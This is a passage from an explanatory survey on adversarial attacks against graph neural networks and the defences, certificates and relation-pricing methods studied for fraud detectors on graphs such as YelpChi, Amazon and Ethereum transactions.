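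Developing a first working attack took about half an hour for GCN-Jaccard and about three days for SVD-GCN. Attacking Pro-GNN required combining several tricks.

### How much protection remained

The main tests used Cora-ML and Citeseer, with 10% of the nodes labelled for training. Attacks on the whole graph could change up to 15% of its links, and attacks on a single node could change up to twice as many links as the node had. The 120 individual targets in each split ranged from nodes with one link to nodes with 15 to 25. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested every defence with and without retraining on the altered graph. They also tuned both the defences and the plain GCN to be more robust without losing accuracy on clean data, so poor configuration doesn't explain the results.

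For attacks on the whole graph, their score compares the model with a graph-free network:

$$\mathrm{RAUC}(c) = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\, db$$

Here $c(b)$ is the model's accuracy under the strongest attack with budget $b$, $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of the graph-free network, and the limit $b_0$ is the break-even budget. The score therefore measures the total advantage from using links up to that budget. They rescaled it so that the graph-free network scores 0% and a perfect model scores 100%. For individual targets, they used the area under the whole accuracy curve.

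These scores were on average 40% lower under adaptive attacks than under attacks planned on an undefended GCN. The 40% is a relative drop in the area under a curve, not a loss of 40 percentage points in accuracy. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases.

Under attack, almost half of the defences were less accurate than the tuned GCN, and most of the others were about as accurate. GRAND and the soft-median method were more accurate than the GCN in some settings, but by less than their developers had reported. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora-ML. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% when the attacker changed only 2% of the links.

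The strongest attacks against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC deleted unusually many links. Any method that discounts neighbours is vulnerable to deletions, because it can lower the weight of a false neighbour but can't recover a genuine one that is missing. A fraudster on a marketplace couldn't attack this way, because they can't delete past trades.

The attacker in these tests knows the model, its weights, the data and the defence, which few real attackers would. Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that attacks planned without this knowledge are also relevant to security. A filter might still stop a spammer who doesn't know about it. But some of the adapted attacks, especially those planned against Pro-GNN, also worked well on other defences, so an attacker doesn't always need to know which defence is in use. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a minimum test for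 new defences. They warn that SVD-GCN would partly pass if the test left out the graphs designed to attack it.

Almost all of these retests concern attacks on links. Only one of the seven defences, SVD-GCN, was designed to handle attribute attacks, and in preliminary tests it offered little more protection against them than a plain GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest a different baseline for such attacks, a model that spreads known labels along links and is unaffected by attribute changes because it uses no attributes.

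*GPromptShield* (2026) also argues that defences fail when they identify false links by one hand-picked property, because an attacker can create false links that pass the check. Instead, it describes a detector that learns from links generated by an attack, so nobody has to choose the property. This makes false links harder to disguise, but an attacker who has the detector can include its output in the attack's objective, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did with other defences.

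### A benchmark without defence-specific attacks

Ngo and colleagues tested nine defences on five graphs, using the same seven attacks and 50 targets per run as in their tests of undefended models. They repeated the tests on five random splits and measured the results with and without retraining. Their attackers mostly plan against a fixed surrogate model and don't know the defence. The study doesn't cover attacks designed to circumvent a particular defence.

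The table shows the average percentage of targets misclassified after one changed link, without retraining. RUNG is a newer robust aggregation method, and RobustGCN is another name for RGCN. The GCN row averages the results of the seven attacks.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, undefended | 26.7 | 25.4 | 30.6 | 38.9 | 36.9 |
| RobustGCN | 26.8 | 22.0 | 31.4 | 26.3 | 25.0 |
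| GCN-Jaccard | 20.8 | 19.6 | 28.5 | – | – |
| GRAND | 16.3 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| RUNG | 18.6 | 18.6 | – | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| GNNGuard | 7.4 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 31.4 | 0.0 |

GNNGuard was the best defence on the three citation graphs. Even with five changed links, attacks made it misclassify 17.6% of targets on average, compared with 33.2% for RUNG, 40.9% for GRAND and 55.6% for RobustGCN. RobustGCN gave almost no protection on Cora or Pubmed, even against attackers who didn't know about it.

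This seems to contradict the earlier retest, which didn't include GNNGuard among the defences that kept an advantage. Much of the difference comes from the kind of attacker each study used. An attack planned on a plain GCN tends to add links between dissimilar nodes, which GNNGuard is designed to remove. The benchmark therefore shows that GNNGuard works well against uninformed attackers, while the retest measured performance against attackers who adapt to the defence.

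Ngo and colleagues ran one attack, PR-BCD, directly on defended models, and its results differed only marginally from those of the version planned on a surrogate model. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a standard attack may be weak if it isn't adjusted to the defence, as Mujkanovic and colleagues warn. They had to switch off GNNGuard's threshold to get useful gradients.

The zero for GNNGuard on Chameleon is misleading. Linked pages there often have different attributes, and GNNGuard removed every link, so no change to the links could affect its predictions. Aslan and colleagues' results on Chameleon suggest that removing all the links could lower accuracy by almost 20 points before any attack. The measure doesn't reflect this loss because it counts only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack.

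GRAND's 2.3% on Chameleon is an attack success rate, and the benchmark's main text rightly counts low values like this as good. An appendix describes them as a failure of the defence, but that would be true only if the model had also lost accuracy on clean data, which attack success rates don't measure.

The ranking of attacks also changed with the graph. Nettack was the strongest attack on the citation graphs but nearly the weakest on Chameleon and Squirrel. On Squirrel, changing one link with Nettack made the GCN misclassify 1.9% of targets, compared with 69.9% for PR-BCD. A defence tested only against Nettack on Squirrel would therefore look effective even if it gave no protection.

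Ngo and colleagues also included a simple attack that uses no gradients. It either links the target to a well-connected node from a random sample or removes one of the neighbours with the most attributes around it. On the citation graphs, it was more effective against GRAND than all six more sophisticated methods in 26 of 30 tests. Ngo and colleagues suggest that defences may be designed for the kind of false links that gradient attacks produce, and so miss simpler ones.

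Among undefended models, GraphSAGE was the most resistant on the citation graphs. On average over budgets of one to five links, Nettack made it misclassify 44.8% of targets without retraining and 48.0% with retraining, compared with 53% to 57% for the other three models with retraining. Nettack's surrogate was a GCN, so part of GraphSAGE's advantage may again come from the attack being poorly suited to it.

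GraphSAGE lost its lead on a larger citation graph of about 169,000 papers. The strongest attack, with five changed links and no retraining, made GraphSAGE misclassify 71.3% of targets and the GCN 58.7%. Only three of the seven attacks finished on this graph within the 120-hour limit, and the test used a single split. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat GraphSAGE as a defence on the basis of its Cora results.

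Tuning also changed attack success, by about five percentage points on average and by as much as 19, and the tuned models were generally more vulnerable on Cora and Citeseer. A developer who compares a tuned defence with an untuned GCN, or the reverse, could easily mistake the effect of tuning for the effect of the defence.

### Adversarial training

Instead of looking for suspicious neighbours, a developer can train the model on attacked graphs. Adversarial training looks for weights that work well even on the worst graph within the budget:

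$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{A' \in \Phi(A)}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(A', X),\, y\big)$$

$\Phi(A)$ is the set of graphs the attacker could produce from $A$. CACC solved a similar problem for attribute changes, with guarantees that depended on its simple model. For a graph neural network, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly in practice, so training uses the best attack a search can find. The method assumes that the attacks used in training resemble the real ones, but not that false links join dissimilar nodes.

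Mujkanovic and colleagues left adversarial training out of their retest for three reasons. It needs a clean graph, and training a model to resist changes to an already poisoned graph may reinforce the attack. An adaptive poisoning attack would also take a great deal of computation, because the attacker would have to simulate a training process that itself contains many attacks. Finally, they thought the reported gains came from other techniques used alongside adversarial training, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled nodes.

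Evasion tests on citation graphs can also overstate robustness because the model usually trains on the whole graph, including the test papers' links. A model that memorised its predictions for the clean graph could repeat them after any attack and look perfectly robust, even though it couldn't classify a new paper. A fairer test adds the test papers only after training, just as new accounts join a marketplace after its model has been trained.

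For attribute attacks on a simplified GCN, Mafi and colleagues replace the computationally intensive search with their formula for the worst change. They then train the model to keep its output stable when attributes change in the direction the formula gives. They report that this recovered a substantial part of the accuracy lost on Cora and Citeseer. However, they generated the test attack with the same formula, so the result doesn't show how well the model would resist an attacker who used another direction.

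### Certificates

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a better attack might succeed. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a given budget can change a particular prediction. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe the two as complementary, since an attack puts an upper limit on a model's robustness and a certificate puts a lower one.

The heterophily study of GraphSAGE calculated its guarantees with randomised smoothing, a majority vote over many randomly altered copies of the graph. In a simple version, each copy loses every link independently with probability $p$. Suppose the correct class wins a share $s$ of the votes on the clean graph, and an attacker then adds $r$ links. All $r$ false links are missing from a share $p^r$ of the copies. Those copies look exactly like copies of the clean graph, so the correct class still wins a share $s$ of them. Even if it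 loses every other copy, it keeps the majority as long as

$$p^r s > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With $p = 0.8$, the prediction is safe against one added link if $s$ is above 0.625, against two if it is above 0.78, and against three if it is above 0.98. No share of votes can guarantee safety against four. The operator estimates $s$ from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

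The guarantee depends on deleting 80% of the links, which also removes most of the genuine ones. A paper with four links keeps fewer than one on average, and the model has to classify it from what is left. With $p = 0.5$, the paper would keep two on average, but then even a unanimous vote couldn't guarantee safety against one false link.

The heterophily study used a more general version. On Cora, its guarantees covered an average of 0.13 added links for GraphSAGE and 0.06 for the GCN. Each guarantee covers a whole number of links, so at most 13% and 6% of correctly classified papers, respectively, had guaranteed protection against even one added link.

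These low shares don't mean that an attacker can change all the other predictions. In Ngo and colleagues' tests, the best attack that changed one link left about two thirds of a GCN's targets on Cora correctly classified. The comparison is rough because the targets were different and the certificate applies to the majority vote, but it suggests that many papers have no certificate and still withstand every known one-link attack.

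A certificate also doesn't show that the prediction is correct, since a graph-free network has one against link changes for every node.

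## Fraud detection when each kind of link has its own price

GNNGuard and similar defences judge links one at a time, but an operator can also ignore a whole relation, meaning a kind of link, such as the one between reviews by the same user. Some relations take more effort to fake than others. Anyone can rate a popular product, but posting from an account with a long history requires first getting one. In *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?*, a 2026 preprint, Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim ask whether a detector should use a given relation, considering both what it reveals about fraud and how much effort it takes to manipulate.

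### The trust trap

The attack takes place after training. Each fraudster can add links to his own node or cut its links to accomplices. If he adds $b_r$ links under relation $r$ at a price of $c_r^+$ each and cuts $k_r$ links at a price of $c_r^-$ each, his budget $B$ requires

$$\sum_r \left(c_r^+\, b_r + c_r^-\, k_r\right) \le B.$$

The prices stand for relative difficulty and not for money, so doubling every price and the budget changes nothing.

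A detector is in what Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim call a trust trap if it beats its graph-free baseline, the same kind of learner without links, on clean data but does no better than the baseline under the worst attack the budget allows:

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}} > 0 \ge \Delta_{\text{rob}}(B, c).$$

$\Delta$ is the detector's AUC minus the baseline's, where AUC is the chance that a random fraudulent node scores higher than a random honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The break-even budget is the smallest budget that puts the detector in a trust trap, measured as a total cost instead of a number of changes. A detector that gained nothing from its links on clean data can't be in a trust trap, even if an attack ruins its performance.

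### Exposure

How much damage one unit of budget can do through a relation depends mainly on how heavily the model relies on that relation, what a link costs and how many links the node already has. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim call this the relation's exposure. For a linear detector and a small attack, it is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{w_r}{c_r^+\, d_r},$$

where $w_r$ is the weight the model gives to the average over the node's neighbours and $d_r$ is the number of those neighbours. With a weight of 1, a price of 1 and four links, the exposure is 0.25. With a weight of 2, a price of 5 and ten links, it is 0.04. The model relies twice as much on the second relation, but a unit of budget does only about a sixth of the damage there. An attacker with a small budget would therefore spend all of it on the first.

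The formula leaves out how different the false neighbours look from the real ones. A similar bound for graph neural networks includes this. In a one-layer network, spending one unit on added links changes a node's score by at most

$$\frac{\Lambda\, \lVert W_r \rVert\, D}{c_r^+\,(d_r + 1)}.$$

Here $\lVert W_r \rVert$ is the most that the relation's weight matrix can stretch a vector, $\Lambda$ limits how strongly the score responds, and $D$ is the largest distance between a false neighbour's attributes and the current average. In a test on one-layer networks, none of 15,590 combinations of node, relation and type of change violated the bound. The bound also ranked nodes fairly well by their vulnerability to added links, but not to cut links, because the damage from cutting links depends on which accomplices the node has.

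Nodes with no links under a relation are the most vulnerable. In the marketplace example, suppose the model treats a missing average as 0. If a fraudster with no trading partners makes one purchase from an honest seller whose value is −1, his average falls from 0 to −1. For a fraudster with nine accomplices whose values are +1, the same purchase lowers the average only from 1 to 0.8.

### Why cutting ties can be cheapest

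Five purchases were enough to hide the original marketplace account because the model classified accounts only by whether their scores were above zero. A detector that ranks accounts by suspicion is harder to evade, since an account that looks slightly suspicious still ranks above most honest ones.

Suppose 2% of an honest account's partners are fraudsters. A fraudster with four accomplices and one honest partner can blend in by adding 195 honest partners, which brings his share down to 2%, or by cutting his ties to all four accomplices. Cutting is cheaper unless each cut costs more than about 49 times as much as adding an honest partner.

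Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim found the same pattern in a synthetic graph with three relations. Under the identity relation, fraudsters had four links each, 80% of them to accomplices. The other two relations were less informative, with ten and thirty links per fraudster. The cheapest way to spring the trap was to cut all the identity ties to accomplices, 3.2 per fraudster on average, and add about 0.72 links per fraudster under the second relation, at a price of 2 each. If $c$ is the price of cutting an identity tie, this attack costs

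$$3.2\,c + 1.45.$$

When the price of an identity tie is 0.5, the attack costs about 3 units. The cost rises with the price until it reaches 30.4, at a price of about 9. Above that price, it costs less to leave the identity ties alone and disguise the other two relations, so raising the price further gives no extra protection.

Links in fraud graphs often record shared behaviour, so a fraudster can avoid creating them, even though nobody can delete a past sale from a marketplace. He can open a new account for every review, pay with a new card each time, or reword a text instead of copying it. A company can hold its stake in another firm through an undisclosed intermediary.

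A platform can raise some of these prices itself, for instance by verifying identities, but raising the price of a relation doesn't help if the cheapest attack never used it. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim made one relation at a time practically impossible to manipulate and recalculated the break-even budget of a linear detector. The budget didn't change in 85% of 146 trials. The relation with the highest exposure per unit of cost was the best one to protect in 15 of 16 cases. Choosing the cheapest or the most informative relation was right in at most seven. However, only one of these cases, YelpChi, used real data, and when the detector was a set of decision trees, choosing by exposure per unit of cost was right for only two of five graphs.

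### Ignoring a relation where it has too few links

Since nodes with few links are the easiest to manipulate, a detector can ignore a relation for those nodes and use it for the rest. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim call this degree gating. With a gate of $\tau$, the detector uses the relation only for nodes with at least $\tau$ links of that kind.

Suppose half of all accounts have no links under some relation and the others have eight. Fraudsters trade only with accomplices, who score +1, and honest accounts trade only with honest sellers, who score −1. An account with no links again gets an average of 0. Each fraudster can add up to two links to honest sellers. A connected fraudster's average falls from 1 to (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, still far above any honest account's. An isolated fraudster's average falls from 0 to −1 with a single link, so he looks more honest than an honest account with no links.

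With a gate of three, the isolated fraudster can't get enough links for the relation to count, so his average stays at 0. The connected fraudster's average stays at 0.6, and he would have to cut six of his eight ties to close the gate. Giving the relation less weight instead would weaken the evidence against the connected fraudster along with the false evidence in favour of the isolated one, and dropping the relation would remove both. But if fraudsters can add three links instead of two, the isolated one opens the gate, his average falls to −1, and the gate no longer helps.

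Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim prove this for linear detectors in a synthetic graph model. A gated detector beats both a detector that drops the relation and any ungated detector, whatever weight it gives the relation, if some nodes are isolated and the attacker can add at least one link but not enough to open the gate. The attacker must also be unable to close the gate or to add enough links to make connected fraudsters look honest. In a numerical check of 36 settings where at least half the nodes were isolated, the best ungated detector always gave the relation a weight of zero, while the gated detector always gained from it.

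The conditions under which gating helps are rarer in practice. Gating helped on two of the 17 relations tested, both informative relations on which part of the fraud was isolated. It raised AUC by up to 0.021 on YelpChi's same-user relation, where 82% of fraudulent reviews have no links, and by up to 0.061 on the same-card relation in a set of card transactions. These gains disappeared once the attacker had a large enough budget to open the gate. On other relations, choosing a gate from limited validation data sometimes lowered AUC, by up to 0.022.

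### Five graphs and two price lists

The main experiments used five fraud or abuse graphs, each with two price lists. The lists differ in the price of one relation, which is easy to manipulate in the cheap scenario and hard in the costly one. Under the other relations, adding a link costs 1 and cutting one costs 2 or 4 in both scenarios.

| Graph | Nodes | Fraudulent (%) | Relation whose price changes | Cheap scenario (add / cut) | Costly scenario (add / cut) |
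|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YelpChi | 45,954 reviews | 14.5 | Same user | 2 / 0.5 | 25 / 25 |
| Amazon | 11,944 users | 6.9 | Similar review text | 1 / 0.5 | 8 / 8 |
| FDCompCN | 5,317 companies | 10.5 | Investment tie | 4 / 0.5 | 8 / 8 |
| S-FFSD | 77,881 card transactions | 17.7 of those labelled | Same card | 2 / 0.5 | 25 / 25 |
| Tolokers | 11,758 crowd workers | 21.8 (banned) | Common task | 1 / 1 | 8 / 8 |

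Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim trained six kinds of graph model on the clean graphs. One was R-GCN, a graph convolutional network with separate weights for each relation and for the node's own attributes. The others were a linear model, decision trees that use neighbour averages, CARE-GNN, a version of GNNGuard, and a version of BWGNN, which filters patterns of variation across the graph.

They attacked every fraudulent test node with several methods and kept the lowest score each node received. For R-GCN and the trees, one method repeatedly tested a large pool of candidate changes to a node's links and made the most damaging one. Making the chosen changes for all nodes at once gave nearly the same AUC as attacking each node separately, so the attacks didn't interfere much with one another.

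Each model was tested with budgets of 2 and 20 in the cheap scenario and a budget of 20 in the costly one, which makes 90 settings across the five graphs.

### How often the links became a liability

The detectors fell into the trust trap in 58 of the 90 settings. According to the full results, links had raised AUC by more than 0.002 in 60 settings before the attack. Only two of those models were still ahead of their baseline afterwards, the versions of GNNGuard and BWGNN on YelpChi in the costly scenario. The count of 58 understates the problem because it leaves out the 30 settings where links hadn't helped before the attack, and every model in those settings also ended below its baseline.

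The table shows the AUC of R-GCN and of an ordinary neural network that uses only attributes.

| Graph | Graph-free network | R-GCN, no attack | Cheap, budget 2 | Cheap, budget 20 | Costly, budget 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YelpChi | 0.836 | 0.915 | 0.043 | 0.009 | 0.639 |
| Amazon | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.739 | 0.588 | 0.594 |
| FDCompCN | 0.715 | 0.631 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| S-FFSD | 0.788 | 0.878 | 0.325 | 0.043 | 0.143 |
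| Tolokers | 0.740 | 0.811 | 0.649 | 0.416 | 0.648 |

On YelpChi, an AUC of 0.043 means a fraudulent review received a higher fraud score than a genuine one only about 4% of the time. If the site accepted false alarms on 1% of genuine reviews, R-GCN would catch 0.1% of the fraudulent ones under this attack, while the graph-free network would catch 17.8%.

With the same budget of 20 units, the attacker lowered R-GCN's AUC on YelpChi to 0.009 in the cheap scenario and to 0.639 in the costly one. Changing a single same-user link costs 25 units in the costly scenario, which exceeds the budget. Links in the other two relations were still cheap to add, and adding them was enough to push R-GCN below the baseline.

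R-GCN handles a node's own attributes separately from those of its neighbours, as GraphSAGE does, but this didn't protect it. One likely reason is that most fraudulent reviews on YelpChi have no same-user links, so a single false one determines the whole same-user average. The number of links also mattered on Tolokers. With a budget of 2 in the cheap scenario, R-GCN's AUC was 0.103 for banned workers with one or two links, 0.420 for those with three to nine, and 0.743 for those with more.

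In FDCompCN, an extreme case, 70% to 91% of the fraudulent companies have no links, depending on the relation, and none of the relations helped to identify fraud. R-GCN was less accurate than the graph-free network before the attack and almost always wrong after it. An operator would have had good reason to drop these relations even without the threat of an attack.

Other detectors held up better on YelpChi, but not well enough. With a budget of 2 in the cheap scenario, the trees fell from 0.960 to 0.442, while their graph-free counterpart stayed at 0.935. The version of GNNGuard fell from 0.917 to 0.169. CARE-GNN lost only seven points, from 0.846 to 0.773, but it had started only one point above its baseline. CARE-GNN and the versions of GNNGuard and BWGNN were also tested against fewer attack methods than R-GCN and the trees, so their results may overstate their robustness.

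Training on attacked graphs helped but did not solve the problem. On YelpChi, it raised R-GCN's AUC under the cheap attack from 0.043 to 0.679, still well below its baseline of 0.836. The trees reached 0.919, close to their baseline of 0.935.

The true worst case may be lower than any of these figures. For R-GCN and the trees, Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim also calculated certificates, which are guaranteed lower bounds on the AUC. In 17 of 20 tests, the bound was more than 0.05 below the AUC under the best attack, so the worst case could lie anywhere between the two.

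### Choosing relations by price

The preprint also proposes CARS-D, a method for deciding which relations to keep. Given a list of prices, it estimates how well each relation would withstand an attack, then produces one set of relations to keep and one set of gates. It attacks these two candidates and the graph-free detector on validation data, and keeps whichever of the three does best.

In 82% of 225 runs, the method returned the graph-free detector, so it is unsurprising that its average AUC was never more than 0.002 below that detector's in any setting. The exceptions include YelpChi's costly scenario, where the method raised the neural network's AUC under attack from 0.836 to 0.897 and that of the trees from 0.935 to 0.952. The certificate for the trees is also 0.952, so no attack within the model can lower their AUC further. On the card transactions, the neural network gained seven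 points in the costly scenario. Links can therefore remain useful under attack if the detector keeps only those that the attacker can't change within its budget.

With so few relations, the planning step adds little. Testing every combination of relations on attacked validation data worked as well as planning in all 50 comparisons, though it required about twice as many attacks. The method's advantage appeared on synthetic graphs with 4 to 12 relations, where it gained 0.112 AUC over the graph-free detector, compared with 0.076 for the same method without relation-specific prices.

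The method also depends on knowing the prices. When Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim gave the linear version estimates that were typically wrong by a factor of two or three, it fell below its baseline in 11 of 40 trials, once by 0.673. The dangerous mistake is to keep a cheap relation because its price was overestimated. Planning with the lowest plausible prices nearly always prevented this, but it also eliminated the average gain, which was only 0.003 even with exact prices. They conclude that an operator who doesn't know the prices should ignore the graph.

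### Prices nobody has measured

None of the prices come from real fraud. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim chose them to represent plausible scenarios, as Wang and Gong did for their attack on Twitter accounts. They partly address this by repeating the test on a linear detector with random prices. Links helped the detector on clean data in 320 cases, and the attack erased the gain in 95% of them. The attack's success therefore doesn't depend on the two particular price lists, although it still depends on how large a budget real fraudsters have.

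The attacker also knows a great deal, including the detector, his accomplices and which labelled nodes are honest. In the main tests, every fraudster uses this knowledge at the same time, which on YelpChi means about 2,700 separate attacks. Far fewer would be enough to cancel the benefit of the links. If a share $f$ of the fraudulent reviews uses the full budget and the rest do nothing, the AUC falls on average to

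$$0.915 - f\,(0.915 - 0.043),$$

which reaches the graph-free network's 0.836 when $f$ is about 9%. This calculation assumes that the attackers are a random selection and that their changes don't affect other reviews. The attackers could do the same damage with fewer reviews if they picked the ones that are easiest to disguise.

The graph-free detector's AUC is constant because the main attacks leave attributes unchanged, which favours the baseline, as in the Metattack experiments. On a real site, changing a rating or posting from a different account may also change the attributes a graph-free detector uses.

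The only data with dates are the card transactions in S-FFSD, which are simulated, so no test on real data shows what happens as fraudsters change their behaviour over time. The two researchers introduced the trust trap in an earlier workshop paper, but the full study doesn't appear to have been peer-reviewed.

### Links that have to fit a database

In the main experiments, a fraudster can add or cut each link separately, but the systems that store the data often don't allow this. A relational database keeps accounts, products and reviews in separate tables. Each row has a primary key that identifies it, such as an account number. A review also contains a foreign key, which is the number of the account that wrote it. A graph-based model can treat every row as a node and every foreign key as an edge.

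Apart from limits on column values, the most important rules in a relational database concern its primary and foreign keys, according to *REDELEX* (2025), a framework for testing neural networks on such databases. Referential integrity requires every foreign key to match an existing primary key, so the database rejects a review by an account that doesn't exist.

This rules out many of the changes that Nettack and Metattack make. Two reviews can't link directly if neither has a field for the other's ID, and a review with one author field can't have two authors. Changing the author means replacing one account with another, which removes one edge and adds one. The attacker can still add new rows, and a product can receive any number of reviews. The database checks only that an account exists, so a fraudster can create new accounts and post reviews from them.

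These rules can even make an attack cheaper. YelpChi links reviews directly if they have the same author. If a fraudster has written five reviews from one account and posts a sixth from it, the new review has five same-user links. Using a fresh account avoids all five with a single change. Cutting them separately would cost 2.5 at the cheap scenario's price of 0.5 per cut, which is more than the smaller budget. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim ran a version of the YelpChi attack that works this way, pricing a fresh account at 0.5 and recalculating every link it affected. They report that the results confirmed their conclusions.

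These rules can also constrain a fraudster. If he posts from an established account, his new post is linked to everything that account has written, including anything suspicious. He can choose which existing account to use, but he can't pick the best neighbour for each link.

A classifier that ignores links can be attacked in a similar way. *CaFA* (2025) describes attacks on neural networks that classify the rows of a table. Changing a row's values takes the attacker some effort, and the new values must obey the rules of the data. These include denial constraints, which forbid certain combinations of values, such as a delivery date earlier than the order date. The attack learns these constraints from the data, including some that every row obeys and others that have a few exceptions. Dropping every relation therefore prevents attacks through a fraud detector's links, but attackers can still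 change the attributes it uses.

On a blockchain, the attacker's changes must also be valid payments. In *The Feature-Space Illusion*, Frankart, Simonetto and Cordy (2026) attacked fraud detectors for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, using data on 633,244 real transactions among 30,231 addresses. The attacker can't set an address's attributes directly, because the detector calculates them from its transactions. Instead, the attack uses the model's gradients to find which change would help, then constructs transactions that produce it, each of which costs money. When a fraud ring has several accounts, the attack concentrates on those hardest to hide.

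With two or three transactions, the attack succeeded 78.4% of the time against GATv2, a network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The transactions cost very little compared with the proceeds of the fraud. GraphSAGE resisted 85.2% of the attacks and also detected fraud very well, with an F1 score of 0.905. Frankart and colleagues suggest that sampling neighbours makes it more stable. However, sampling doesn't reduce a neighbour's average influence, and GraphSAGE differs from GATv2 in other ways, such as treating a node's own attributes separately from its neighbours'.

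Attacks designed for one model often failed on another, unlike Nettack's attacks, which transferred well. Frankart and colleagues therefore see promise in combining several models. Training on attacked data improved performance by up to 53.6% in models that learn how to weight each node's neighbours, but made sampling-based models worse.

Finding out whether the links had become a liability would require a comparison with a classifier that ignores them, not just an attack success rate. This comparison would be fairer on Ethereum than in a setting where only links change, because a new transaction can alter an address's attributes as well as its neighbours.
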